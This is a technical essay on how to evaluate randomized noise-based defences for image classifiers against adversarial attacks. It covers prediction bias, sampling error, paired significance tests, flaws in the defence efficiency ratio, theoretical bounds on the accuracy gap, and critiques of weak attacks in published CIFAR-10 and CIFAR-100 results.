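*A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) lists several similar measures for comparing a defended network with an undefended one. Two are the share of images that only the undefended network classifies correctly and the share that only the defended network classifies correctly. Another is the mean absolute change in the probability of the correct class, over images that both networks classify correctly.

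That last measure needs two changes before it can describe prediction bias. First, the evaluator should average the probability over noise draws before taking the difference, and keep the difference's sign. Suppose the correct class has probability 0.8 at mean noise, and 0.7 or 0.9 with equal chance when the noise is on. The mean absolute change is 0.1, but the average probability is still 0.8. Second, the evaluator should drop the restriction to images that both networks get right, because it excludes every image on which the shift caused an error.

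The breakdown by class matters because a shift can favour one class on many images. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class. If the noise raises the score for "cat" on most images, the network might misclassify 60 dogs as cats that it used to get right, while correctly classifying 55 cats that it used to miss. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, but accuracy on dogs would fall by 6. A uniform shift like this is probably easy to correct, because the defender can estimate it on separate images and subtract it from the logits.

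### How many draws are enough

With K draws, the estimated mean of a logit has a standard error of s/√K, where s is the logit's standard deviation across draws. If s = 0.5, 100 draws give a standard error of 0.05, and halving that error takes 400 draws. The share of draws that classify an image correctly has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K), where p is the true share. For p = 0.92 and K = 100, this error is about 2.7 percentage points.

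Images whose mean margin is close to zero need the most draws. If the mean margin is 0.3s, averaging 10 draws gives the wrong class 17% of the time, and averaging 150 draws does so about 0.01% of the time.

Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, tested a defence that alters each image in many small random steps before classifying it. For many images, the predicted label varied when they averaged about 10 runs but was consistently correct with about 150. They argue that evaluations with few runs are unsound, because chance alone can make a borderline image look like a successful attack. That holds if the deployed system also averages over many runs, but if it uses a single run, those chance errors are real errors that its users will see.

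Sampling error also inflates the apparent size of the bias. The length of an estimated shift vector is never negative, so random errors in its entries can't cancel out. If a network has no bias and ten logits with s = 0.5 each, the vector estimated from 100 draws will have a typical length of about 0.16. An evaluator can correct for this by splitting the draws into two halves, estimating the shift vector from each, and taking the dot product of the two estimates. On average, this equals the true squared length.

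Drawing one set of random weights for a whole batch saves computation, but it exposes every image in the batch to the same sampling error. Horváth and colleagues show that averaging k quantities with correlation ζ multiplies the variance by (1 + ζ(k − 1))/k, which never falls below ζ. If the errors on 10,000 images had a correlation of 0.1, averaging over the images would reduce the standard error to about 32% of its value for one image, instead of 1%. Adding images would barely reduce it further, so it would be better to draw more sets of weights.

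### Accuracy changes in both directions

Suppose the mean-noise network and the averaged noisy network classify the same 10,000 images. Going from the first network to the second, 300 correct predictions become wrong and 200 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy falls by 1.0 percentage point, a net loss of 100 correct predictions, although correctness changed on 500 images, or 5%.

Let n₁₀ be the number of right-to-wrong changes, n₀₁ the number of wrong-to-right changes and N the number of images. The standard error of the accuracy difference is

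√(n₁₀ + n₀₁ − (n₁₀ − n₀₁)²/N) / N = √499 / 10,000 ≈ 0.22 points

so a 95% interval for the loss runs from about 0.6 to 1.4 points. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and treated accuracies of 90% and 89% as results from separate sets of images would get a standard error of 0.43 points, almost twice as large.

McNemar's test uses the same counts. Its statistic is (n₁₀ − n₀₁)/√(n₁₀ + n₀₁), here 100/√500 ≈ 4.5, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that images on which both networks are right or both are wrong do not affect the statistic. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), citing work by Dietterich, recommends McNemar's test over the test for a difference between two separate proportions when comparing two classifiers.

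The drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how many predictions changed. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which could disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of images.

In research on updating deployed models, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls harmful changes, those from right to wrong, negative flips. Their rate in the worked example is 3%. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) regards changes from one wrong class to another as benign. These changes don't reduce accuracy, but they still show that the noise moved the output, so a measurement of bias should include them.

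These counts measure the effect of the shift only if the noisy network's prediction is an average over many draws. On the image with b = −0.3, two single draws from the same network differ in correctness about 15% of the time. Comparing single draws with the mean-noise network would also count many changes caused by the spread between draws.

Detecting a small accuracy loss takes a very large test set. Suppose the noise truly lowers accuracy by 0.2 points and changes whether the prediction is correct on 5% of images. Under the power formula in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test at the 5% level on 10,000 images would detect this loss only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 98,000 images. This uncertainty about the loss becomes a serious problem when a score divides by it.

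### The defence efficiency score

To weigh the robustness a defence gains against the accuracy it loses, Wang and colleagues divide the rise in failed attacks, Δd, by the loss of clean accuracy, Δt. They compute this defence efficiency score, Δd/Δt, at several strengths of a defence, such as several noise levels, and compare the means.

The score is unreliable when the loss is close to zero. The table applies the formula to individual settings from their CIFAR-10 results, with the gain averaged over PGD attacks of several sizes. The last column adds a correction they use in practice.

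| Defence | Gain Δd (points) | Loss Δt (points) | Δd/Δt | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | 0.22 | 0.01 | 22 | 1.0 |
| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 10.74 | 1.13 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| Random switching, 30 × 30 | 40.52 | 0.48 | 84 | 60 |

By the plain formula, activation pruning scores more than twice as high as Gaussian noise, although it stopped almost no additional attacks. Its accuracy loss is 0.01 percentage points, or one image in 10,000. Because the formula divides by this loss, one more error would halve the score and one fewer would make it undefined. Wang and colleagues list a deviation of 0.028 points for activation pruning's accuracy, almost three times the loss.

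Their correction replaces Δt with Δt + η, where η = 0.002, or 0.2 points if accuracy is a fraction between 0 and 1. This gives activation pruning a sensible score, but the same problem then arises for defences that raise clean accuracy by about 0.2 points. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a defence that applies small transformations to an image and averages the network's internal features. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 74.90% to 75.09% at one setting and 75.16% at another. If both settings stopped an extra 10% of attacks, the corrected score would be 1,000 for the first and −167 for the second, even though the second has better clean accuracy.

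Often the experiment can't establish whether clean accuracy fell or rose. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) reports a clean accuracy of 84.0 ± 1.0% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary network and 83.3 ± 0.4% after adding Gaussian noise to its weights. If the ± figures are independent standard deviations, the difference of 0.7 points has a standard deviation of 1.1. For a robustness gain of 20 points, a loss of 0.7 gives a score of 29. A loss one standard deviation larger, 1.8 points, would give 11, and the score grows without limit as the loss approaches zero.

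Averaging the score over several strengths makes this worse, because the settings with the smallest losses dominate the mean. Suppose a weak setting gains 1 point for a loss of 0.05 and a strong one gains 20 for a loss of 4. Their scores are 20 and 5, with a mean of 12.5, whereas the total gain divided by the total loss is 5.2.

This may have affected the results of Wang and colleagues on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The unprotected network had an accuracy of 99.04%, and Gaussian noise at the setting they list lowered it by 0.02 points. Random switching had the higher mean score under PGD, 76.6 to 71.8, but Gaussian noise led 82.8 to 74.9 under a variant of PGD with a different loss function. Because the drops in accuracy are so small, neither lead means much. On CIFAR-10, random switching scored more than five times as high as Gaussian noise under both attacks. It lowered accuracy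 by about half a point, and no plausible error in that figure would put Gaussian noise ahead.

Other summaries avoid dividing by the loss in clean accuracy. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) subtracts the undefended network's accuracy on adversarial examples from the defended network's. This difference is stable, but it leaves out the loss in clean accuracy. *BUZz* (2019) reports both the defended network's clean accuracy and the total drop from the undefended network's clean accuracy to the defended network's accuracy under the best known attack. For the defence of Hill and colleagues on CIFAR-10, with their strongest attack, these numbers are 84.1% and 40.4 points. Both remain well defined if the defence doesn't reduce clean accuracy, so a pair like this is safer to report.

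### Comparing defences at matched clean accuracy

Another way to avoid the ratio is to tune the defences to the same clean accuracy and then compare their robustness under the same attack. Wang and colleagues did this in part of their evaluation, but the match was only approximate, with listed CIFAR-10 accuracies ranging from 76.02% to 79.16%.

Two of their settings had nearly the same clean accuracy, 78.65% for dropout at a rate of 0.3 and 78.69% for random switching with 30 × 30 blocks. On average, 29.6% of PGD attacks failed against dropout and 69.7% against random switching. Because the clean accuracies are so close, this 40-point difference is much easier to interpret than a ratio of scores.

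If no two settings have the same clean accuracy, an evaluator can interpolate. Gaussian noise had 78.04% clean accuracy and stopped 39.9% of attacks. Dropout stopped 29.6% at 78.65% clean accuracy and 32.6% at 76.02%. Interpolating linearly between the two dropout settings gives about 30.3% at 78.04% clean accuracy, almost 10 points below Gaussian noise.

The ranking can depend on the accuracy chosen for the match, so plotting robust accuracy against clean accuracy is more informative than making a single comparison. The evaluator should tune the noise level on images outside the test set. Otherwise, a setting may appear to match only because it did well on the test images by chance.

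The defences also have to be matched on accuracy under the prediction rule that the defender will deploy. Suppose two defences both reach 90% with single draws, but averaging over many draws would raise one to 93% and leave the other at 90%. Matching them on single-draw accuracy hides the 3 points that the first could recover. Matching equalizes the accuracy loss, but it doesn't show how much of that loss is due to prediction bias.

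### Why a separately trained network is the wrong baseline for bias

The drop in clean accuracy from a separately trained network without noise, the usual baseline in papers on defences, is the sum of two differences:

- the ordinary network's accuracy minus the noise-trained network's accuracy with its noise held at the mean
- the noise-trained network's accuracy with its noise held at the mean minus its accuracy with the noise on

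Only the second difference, between the noise-trained network's accuracy at mean noise and its accuracy with the noise on, measures the noise's effect at test time. The first, between the ordinary network and the noise-trained one at mean noise, reflects how training with noise changed the weights, along with chance differences between training runs, and it can be negative. For example, an ordinary network might score 94.0%, and a noise-trained one 95.0% at mean noise and 94.2% with the noise on. Comparing the first and last scores would suggest that the defence raises accuracy by 0.2 points, although the noise lowers it by 0.8 points at test time.

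Training with noise changes the function a network learns. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) considers a two-class problem in which h(x) is the probability of class 1 at input x. A model trained on inputs with added noise then learns a blurred version of h, averaged over the noise distribution. (Strictly, this requires the inputs to be spread evenly over the region that the noise covers.)

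A one-dimensional example shows how much the two differences can differ in size. Suppose class 1 occupies only the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, and the input is x = 0. A model trained without noise assigns class 1 a probability of 1 there. A model trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 assigns it 0.38, so it picks the wrong class even with the noise off at test time. Turning the noise on blurs the function again and lowers the average probability to 0.28. The prediction bias is therefore −0.11, while the total drop from the model trained without noise is 0.72, most of it caused by training with noise.

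Training with noise can also raise clean accuracy, as Rakin and colleagues found for their adversarially trained network. *Randomized Adversarial Training via Taylor Expansion* (2023) offers a possible reason. It gives an upper bound on the gap between training and test error, for both clean and attacked inputs, that shrinks when the losses contain less information about the randomized weights. But an upper bound can shrink without the error falling, so this only suggests why accuracy might rise.

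Some defences add noise only during training. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) trains networks on graphics processors at reduced voltage, which causes random hardware errors, and then runs the trained networks without noise. With no noise at test time, the prediction bias is exactly zero, and any change in clean accuracy comes from training.

Noise that stays on at test time may also improve robustness mainly through its effect on training. *Decoherence as Defence and the Magnitude of Noise Regularisation* (2026) studies noisy quantum neural networks that detect network intrusions. In a single training run, the noisy network kept 85.2% accuracy under PGD and lost about one percentage point of clean accuracy. Tests over seven training runs traced the robustness to a change in the decision boundary during training, not to the weaker gradients that the noise produces at test time.

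The same work warns that estimates from only a few training runs are unreliable. This is another drawback of the separately trained baseline, since each network must be trained several times before a small difference can be trusted. An evaluator can measure the prediction bias of one trained network without retraining it, because both sides of the comparison use the same weights.

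## How the same randomness hinders an attack, and what the accuracy gap shows

A gradient-based attack computes gradients using one draw of the noise, but the defender classifies the altered image using another. The two draws produce different networks, so the attack works only to the extent that it transfers from one to the other.

Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels on the attacker's draw, and g₂ the gradient on the defender's draw. Their gradient similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

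cos θ = g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

The cosine similarity, cos θ, between the gradient on the attacker's draw, g₁, and the gradient on the defender's draw, g₂, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. When the attacker moves the image a short distance α along g₁, the loss rises by about α‖g₁‖ on the attacker's draw and by about α‖g₂‖ cos θ on the defender's. With a similarity of 0.25, the attack has a quarter of the effect it would have if the attacker knew the defender's draw. Ma, Dong and Xu derive their minimum noise level from a limit on this similarity.

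An attacker can recover part of the lost effect by averaging gradients over many draws. Suppose all gradients have the same length and every pair has similarity c. The mean gradient is then √c times as long as a single one, and moving along it achieves, on average, √c of the full effect. For c = 0.25, the attacker achieves half the full effect and cannot recover the rest by averaging more draws, because it depends on the particular draw the defender will use. For c = 0.9, a single-draw gradient already achieves 90% of the full effect and the mean gradient 95%, so the noise gives almost no protection.

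Plain PGD also averages out some of the randomness if each step uses a fresh draw. The random parts of the gradients partly cancel over the steps, while the shared part adds up.

### Gradient spread and failed attacks

Wang and colleagues argue that an attack on a stochastic network must find a weakness common to all its variants, and is therefore strictly harder than an attack on a deterministic network. They trained several networks with the same architecture but different starting weights, and found that the adversarial examples for one image lay in different places for each network.

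The argument is too strong, because a change to the image needn't fool every draw. If it fools 90% of draws, it beats a single-draw prediction 90% of the time. But the attacker must use the same altered image for every draw, so a single-draw defence is at least as robust as its draws would be on average if the attacker knew each draw in advance. It can still be less robust than the same network with the noise fixed at its mean, since noise may make every draw worse. Draws that share one set of trained weights, as under dropout or Gaussian noise, also probably have much more in common than networks trained separately.

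Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this. For each defence, they recorded the standard deviation of the input gradient across random draws (averaged over pixels) and the share of PGD attacks that failed (averaged over several attack sizes).

| Defence | Gradient spread | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 29.18% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 0.034 | 29.40% |
| Dropout, rate 0.1 | 0.114 | 29.60% |
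| Dropout, rate 0.3 | 0.230 | 29.63% |
| Dropout, rate 0.7 | 0.519 | 32.62% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.641 | 39.92% |
| Random switching, 10 × 10 | 0.738 | 61.03% |
| Random switching, 30 × 30 | 0.798 | 69.70% |

When dropout at a rate of 0.3 was added to the noise-free network, the spread rose from 0 to 0.23, but the share of failed attacks rose by less than half a percentage point. The gradients had become random, but the attack worked about as well as before. Either the gradients still pointed in nearly the same direction, or their random parts cancelled over the attack's 100 steps. The noise explains little of the 29% failure rate, since weak attacks often fail against the undefended network too. At a size limit of 8/255, every attack succeeded against pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise, while 51.1% succeeded against random switching.

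The spread depends on the scale of the loss, so it does not measure gradient similarity. Doubling the loss doubles the spread but leaves the angles between gradients unchanged. A spread of 0.23 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.95 if a typical pixel has a mean gradient of 1, but only about 0.16 if the mean is 0.1. The share of failed attacks also differs from robust accuracy. Each attack targeted one particular wrong class, so an image that ended up in some other wrong class presumably counted as a failed attack.

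The size of the spread also does not fully explain why attacks fail. The spread is 15% larger with the smallest switching network than with Gaussian noise, while the share of failed attacks is 21 percentage points higher. Wang and colleagues sampled one pixel's gradient 200 times under each defence. The values formed a single peak with pruning, dropout and Gaussian noise, but less clearly so with switching. They also attacked each network with its randomness disabled. Against the first three defences, this worked about as well as averaging over random draws and took a fraction of the computation. Against switching, attacking one fixed path worked less well than the ordinary attack.

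For dropout and Gaussian noise, then, the network without noise was a good stand-in for all the draws. A defender can limit both the prediction bias and the spread between draws by keeping every draw close to the mean-noise network, but this also gives the attacker a fixed target that resembles whichever draw comes next.

### Averaging also smooths the function

Averaging over noise also makes the probability of each class vary more smoothly with the input. This effect doesn't depend on the attacker using the wrong draw, because the attacker has to attack the smoother function even if they compute the average exactly.

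Suppose a classifier assigns class A to every x above 0, and the input is x = 0.1, for which A is correct. Without noise, the classifier always answers A, and an attacker who moves the input to −0.1 always changes the answer. Now suppose the defender adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the input. The probability of A is then 57.9% at x = 0.1 and 42.1% at x = −0.1, so the attack lowers accuracy by 15.8 points instead of 100. But the noise also lowers clean accuracy on this input from 100% to 57.9%. If the defender takes a majority vote over many draws, the noise doesn't help here, because the vote still switches at 0.

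Low gradient similarity hinders an attacker who takes too few draws, but more computation removes part of that protection. Smoothing is a property of the average over draws, so it remains when the attacker takes more of them. An experiment with a weak attack can't separate the two effects, which is one reason to look for bounds that hold against every attack.

### The gap as boundary error

A classifier's robust error, the share of inputs it gets wrong under attack, splits into two parts:

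robust error = clean error + boundary error

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) credits this split to Zhang and colleagues (2019). For a deterministic classifier, the boundary error is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly without an attack but misclassifies under one. These inputs lie within the attacker's reach of a decision boundary. Since accuracy is one minus error, the boundary error equals the accuracy gap.

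With single-draw predictions, each input has a probability of error instead of a fixed answer. The accuracy gap is the largest increase in that probability that an attacker can cause, averaged over inputs. As Pinot and colleagues point out, the split into clean error and boundary error doesn't prove that clean and robust accuracy must conflict, because both errors can be small. But a defender who works only on the boundary error can neglect the clean error.

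### Bounds from how distinguishable the outputs are

If a clean image and its attacked version produce nearly the same distribution over classes, the attack can't have raised the chance of an error by much. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, turned this into a theorem. They measure how distinguishable two distributions are by the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence. The theorem assumes that for every input, and every change to it of size at most α, the divergence between the two output distributions is at most r. Then

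gap ≤ 1 − e⁻ʳ · E[e^(−H)]

where H is the entropy of the output distribution at the clean input, and the average E runs over inputs. Entropy is 0 when every draw gives the same class and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of classes, when all classes are equally likely.

The proof starts from the fact that the rise in the chance of an error is at most the probability that one draw at the attacked input and an independent draw at the clean input give different classes. By Jensen's inequality, the probability that they agree is at least e^(−D−H), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since D is at most r, the bound follows. The bound holds for every change to the image within the size limit, including those an attacker finds by averaging over any number of draws.

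If Gaussian noise is added to the image and the attack's Euclidean length is at most α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is at most α²/(2σ²). If the noise is added at a later layer, α becomes the furthest the attack can move that layer's input. Layers after the noise don't affect this bound, because processing two distributions in the same way can't make them easier to tell apart. These formulas apply only to additive noise that varies in every direction, so they don't cover dropout masks.

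The theorem is loose when draws disagree on clean inputs. Suppose a network predicts "dog" in 90% of draws and "cat" in the rest, on every image. Then e^(−H) is about 0.72, and the bound allows a gap of 28 points even for an attack of size zero, which can't lower accuracy. The looseness comes from the first step of the proof, which treats ordinary disagreement between draws as if the attacker had caused it.

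The 2021 paper avoids this by using the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. "The answer is wrong" is one such event, so the gap can't exceed this distance. For Gaussian noise on the image the bound is

gap ≤ 2Φ(α/(2σ)) − 1

which gives about 4 points when α is a tenth of σ, 38 points when α equals σ, and 68 points when α is twice σ. It holds for any network placed after the noise, even an untrained one, so it contains no information about accuracy on its own. It becomes useful once someone measures clean accuracy. Pinot and colleagues scale pixels from −1 to 1 and report over 82% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a guaranteed 45% against attacks of Euclidean length 0.5. With σ = 0.5, subtracting 38 points from the clean accuracy gives roughly that figure.

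The guarantee is almost useless against attacks under the usual limit on the change to each pixel. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 pixel values by 0.06 gives a total change with a Euclidean length of about 3.3. With σ = 0.5, the bound then allows a gap of 99.9 points. The results of experiments with such attacks therefore depend entirely on the strength of the attack the evaluator used.

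### Noise just before the last layer

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *A Stochastic Neural Network for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Robustness*, derived a bound for a case where everything is easy to compute. There are two classes, and Gaussian noise enters just before the final linear layer. The score is w·(f(x) + z) + b, where f(x) is the list of features from the earlier layers and z is noise with covariance Σ. Its standard deviation over draws is s = √(wᵀΣw). If an attack can move the noise-free score by at most Δ, then

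gap ≤ Δ / (s√(2π))

At a margin m, the probability of a correct answer is Φ(m/s). An attack reduces the margin by at most Δ, and the slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π).

This design isolates the smoothing effect. The noise only shifts the score, so the gradient of the score with respect to the image is the same in every draw and the gradient similarity is 1. Only a linear layer follows the noise, so the scores have no prediction bias either. Any effect of the noise on single-draw accuracy at test time therefore comes from the spread between draws.

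More noise tightens the bound, but it also moves clean accuracy towards 50%. The table applies the formula to two images, with an attack that lowers the margin by 1.5. Each cell gives clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and the gap between them.

| s | Image with margin 1 | Image with margin 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.7%, 15.9%, 81.9 points | 100.0%, 84.1%, 15.9 points |
| 2 | 69.1%, 40.1%, 29.0 points | 84.1%, 59.9%, 24.3 points |
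| 10 | 54.0%, 48.0%, 6.0 points | 57.9%, 52.0%, 5.9 points |

On the left-hand image, the attack makes the mean margin negative, and noise raises the attacked accuracy from 15.9% towards 50%. On the right-hand image, the mean margin stays positive under attack, and noise lowers the attacked accuracy from 84.1% towards 50%. So this kind of noise helps only on images where the attack makes the mean margin negative, and even there it can't raise accuracy above 50%.

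Eustratiadis and colleagues trained networks to make s large while holding the length of each weight vector at 1, so that training could not inflate s by enlarging the weights. On CIFAR-10 their network reached 84.4% clean accuracy and 72.0% under PGD with a limit of 8/255 and gradients averaged over 50 draws. The same architecture without a defence reached 84.2% clean accuracy and 0.8% under PGD.

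Eustratiadis and colleagues' own bound can't explain so large an improvement with no loss of clean accuracy, and one of their control experiments suggests that the attack was too weak. They trained a network without noise, froze it, and then trained only the noise. The resulting model kept 70.3% accuracy under PGD. An attacker could instead have ignored the noise and attacked the frozen network directly. Once a wrong class leads without noise, adding zero-mean Gaussian noise puts the correct class back ahead in fewer than half of the draws. If the frozen network was as vulnerable as the undefended one, this attack would have left at most about 50% accuracy. Eustratiadis and colleagues did check for misleading gradients and found, for example, that PGD reduced accuracy more than the one-step attack and that unlimited changes to the input reduced it to zero. A defence can pass both checks even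 if its true robust accuracy is much lower than reported.

### Accuracy at different noise levels

In their 2019 experiments, Pinot and colleagues added noise to the image during both training and testing of a 28-layer residual network. The attacks averaged over 80 draws at every step. On CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise had these effects, with pixels again scaled from −1 to 1 and a PGD limit of 0.06, which is close to 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale:

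| σ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% | 38.4% | 57.4 |
| 0.01 | 95.4% | 40.8% | 54.6 |
| 0.32 | 87.6% | 56.6% | 31.0 |
| 0.50 | 82.4% | 58.7% | 23.7 |

At σ = 0.32, the noisy network had about the same clean accuracy as an adversarially trained one (87.6% against 87.3%), and its accuracy under PGD was 11 points higher. Pinot and colleagues concluded that randomized defences can compete with adversarial training, though they cautioned that averaging over many more draws would weaken the result.

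The first row of the table is a better reason for caution, because 38.4% accuracy under PGD at this limit is implausibly high for an undefended network. Eustratiadis and colleagues measured 0.8% on theirs. Differences in architecture might explain some of the difference, but the attack was probably weak. All the PGD figures may therefore be too high, and the comparison with adversarial training is unreliable. On ImageNet, the ranking under PGD was reversed. A network with noise of σ = 0.1 had 62.5% clean and 6.1% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained network had 73.9% and 23.9%.

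The CIFAR-100 results cover more noise levels and a second attack, Carlini–Wagner, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

| σ | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner, 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 79.0% | 18.7% | 31.6% |
| 0.05 | 76.8% | 25.4% | 41.0% |
| 0.13 | 72.6% | 26.0% | 42.8% |
| 0.32 | 62.7% | 29.9% | 40.0% |
| 0.50 | 55.3% | 30.8% | 35.1% |

The Carlini–Wagner column probably overstates robustness too. At σ = 0.01, accuracy was 23.5% after 20 steps of this attack and 31.6% after 60, although a longer attack should lower accuracy at least as much. The extra steps probably find smaller changes that leave the image only just across the decision boundary, so a fresh draw of the noise often moves it back to the correct side.

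### Why a small gap is not a success in itself

A network with 85% clean and 55% robust accuracy has twice the gap of one with 60% and 45% (30 points against 15), but is more accurate on both measures. A network that ignores the image and picks one of ten equally common classes at random has 10% clean accuracy, 10% robust accuracy and no gap.

The accuracy gap shrinks if robust accuracy rises, but it also shrinks if clean accuracy falls faster than robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, between σ = 0.13 and σ = 0.5, the gap under Carlini–Wagner narrowed from 29.8 to 20.2 points while both accuracies fell, so the noisier network was worse. Under PGD, the gap narrowed by 22.1 points over the same range because robust accuracy rose by 4.8 points and clean accuracy fell by 17.3.

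Prediction bias can narrow the gap in the same way. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and an attacker can make it misclassify 40 of those 90. Robust accuracy is then 50%, and the gap is 40 points. Now suppose the noise shifts the average scores so that the network misclassifies 10 of those 40 vulnerable images even without an attack. Clean accuracy falls to 80% and robust accuracy stays at 50%, so the gap narrows to 30 points although the network is no more robust than before. Images with small margins are the most likely to change class when the scores shift and also the easiest to attack, so the images misclassified because of bias probably often include ones that were already vulnerable.

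The gap is still useful in two situations. When two networks have equal clean accuracy, the one with the smaller gap has the higher robust accuracy. When there is a proven upper limit on the gap, subtracting it from the measured clean accuracy gives a lower limit on robust accuracy.

### Reporting both accuracies over the noise level

A sound comparison plots clean and robust accuracy against σ, starting at σ = 0. Results for this undefended model can show that the attack is weak, as they do for CIFAR-10. The evaluator also needs to state the prediction rule, the attack, its size limit and the number of random draws per gradient.

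Curves also show when the best noise level depends on the attack. Of the levels in the table, σ = 0.13 gave the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Carlini–Wagner, while accuracy under PGD was still rising slowly at σ = 0.5. Testing only σ = 0.5 would have missed the Carlini–Wagner peak.

Values of σ are comparable only when the same type of noise is added in the same place. When Pinot and colleagues moved Gaussian noise from the image to the first layer's activations, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.6% at σ = 2, about the same as at σ = 0.32 on the image. For defences that add noise in different places, plotting accuracy under attack against clean accuracy gives a better comparison.

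A defender with both curves can choose σ according to how often attacks will occur. If a fraction q of inputs are attacked images, overall accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. If the CIFAR-100 figures for PGD are accurate, σ = 0.05 gives higher overall accuracy than σ = 0.01 once attackers alter more than about 25% of the inputs. Raising σ from 0.13 to 0.5 improves overall accuracy only if they alter more than 78%.

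## Noise added to a network that was trained without it

A defender can add noise to a trained classifier without retraining it, but the weights are then not adjusted for the shift that the noise causes in the average output. Any stored batch normalization statistics also come from runs without noise.

These defences make it easy to measure how much the noise reduces clean accuracy. If the noise leaves every weight and activation unchanged on average, the network at mean noise is the original network. Because that network was not retrained, any drop in clean accuracy comes from prediction bias and the variation between noise draws.

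### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon and colleagues prune activations at random and favour the large ones. For a layer with activations hⱼ, the procedure is:

1. Give activation j the probability pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ|.
2. Draw r activations with these probabilities, with replacement.
3. Set every activation that never came up to zero.
4. Divide each survivor by 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ, its probability of coming up at least once.

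Step 4 keeps each activation's mean unchanged. In the main experiments, r equals the number of activations in the layer. An activation of average size then survives about 63% of the time, one three times as large about 95% of the time, and one a tenth as large about 10% of the time. Dropout that kept every activation with 63% probability would give the large activation a standard deviation more than three times as high as this rule does. Dhillon and colleagues say the method can be used on a network trained without it because it favors large activations.

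Even with each prediction averaged over several runs, pruning lowered the clean accuracy of a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 83.3%. Averaging removes much of the spread between draws, so a large part of the 6.5-point loss is probably prediction bias. Wang and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.01 points with the same defence, presumably because they pruned far less. In six Atari games, pruning lowered a game-playing network's unattacked scores by 4.5% to 65.8%.

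In return, accuracy under FGSM rose by 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 points for attacks that changed pixel values by up to 1, 2 and 4 out of 255, respectively. The attacker averaged the gradient over 100 draws. Dhillon and colleagues also computed an iterative attack on the pruned network, with ten draws per step, and separately on the original network.

| Attack size | Original network | Pruned network, attack computed on it | Pruned network, attack computed on the original |
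|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At size 4, an attacker who ignored the pruning did 26 points more damage than one who tried to account for it. The 76.7% therefore reflects noisy gradients more than robustness. *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* notes that a later attack, which averaged gradients over random draws, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

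Pruning lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network much less, from 75.0% to 74.1%. Adversarial training may make a network less sensitive to noise in its activations as well as to changes in its input.

### Gaussian noise on trained weights

Dhillon and colleagues also tried plain Gaussian noise, both additive and multiplicative, on the weights and on the activations of the same network. None of these versions made it more robust. In contrast, *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* reports that additive noise with σ = 0.01 on the weights of a small CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy under one attack from 0% to 69.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 84.0% to 83.3%.

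The disagreement probably comes from the attack, which was a Carlini–Wagner attack computed on the network without noise and aimed at a chosen wrong class. Its confidence setting determines how far that class's logit must exceed the others. At confidence 0, the image barely crosses the decision boundary, so noise can easily restore the correct prediction. Accuracy with noisy weights fell to 8.9% at confidence 5 and 0.2% at confidence 10.

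Symmetric noise would restore the correct class in at most half of the draws, so the weight noise probably also shifts the average margin on these images back towards the correct class. This would be the same kind of shift as prediction bias, but it would help the defender.

Under targeted PGD with perturbations limited to 0.03 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, accuracy was 43.5% without noise, 77.5% with one noisy draw and 67.3% with an ensemble of ten. The ensemble probably did worse than the single draw because averaging brings the prediction closer to that of the noise-free network, which the attacker had used to craft the perturbations. The attack was also weak, since the undefended network still classified more than two fifths of the images correctly.

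### How noise misleads a query-only attacker

A query-only attacker who sees the classifier's scores can submit an image and a slightly changed copy, and check whether the change lowered the correct class's margin. Some attacks estimate the gradient from many such differences in margin. Others, such as Square Attack, try random changes and keep those that lower the margin.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add fresh Gaussian noise to the image at every query. If f is the margin, τu the attacker's random change and σ the noise level, the attacker sees

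D = f(x + τu + σv₁) − f(x + σv₂)

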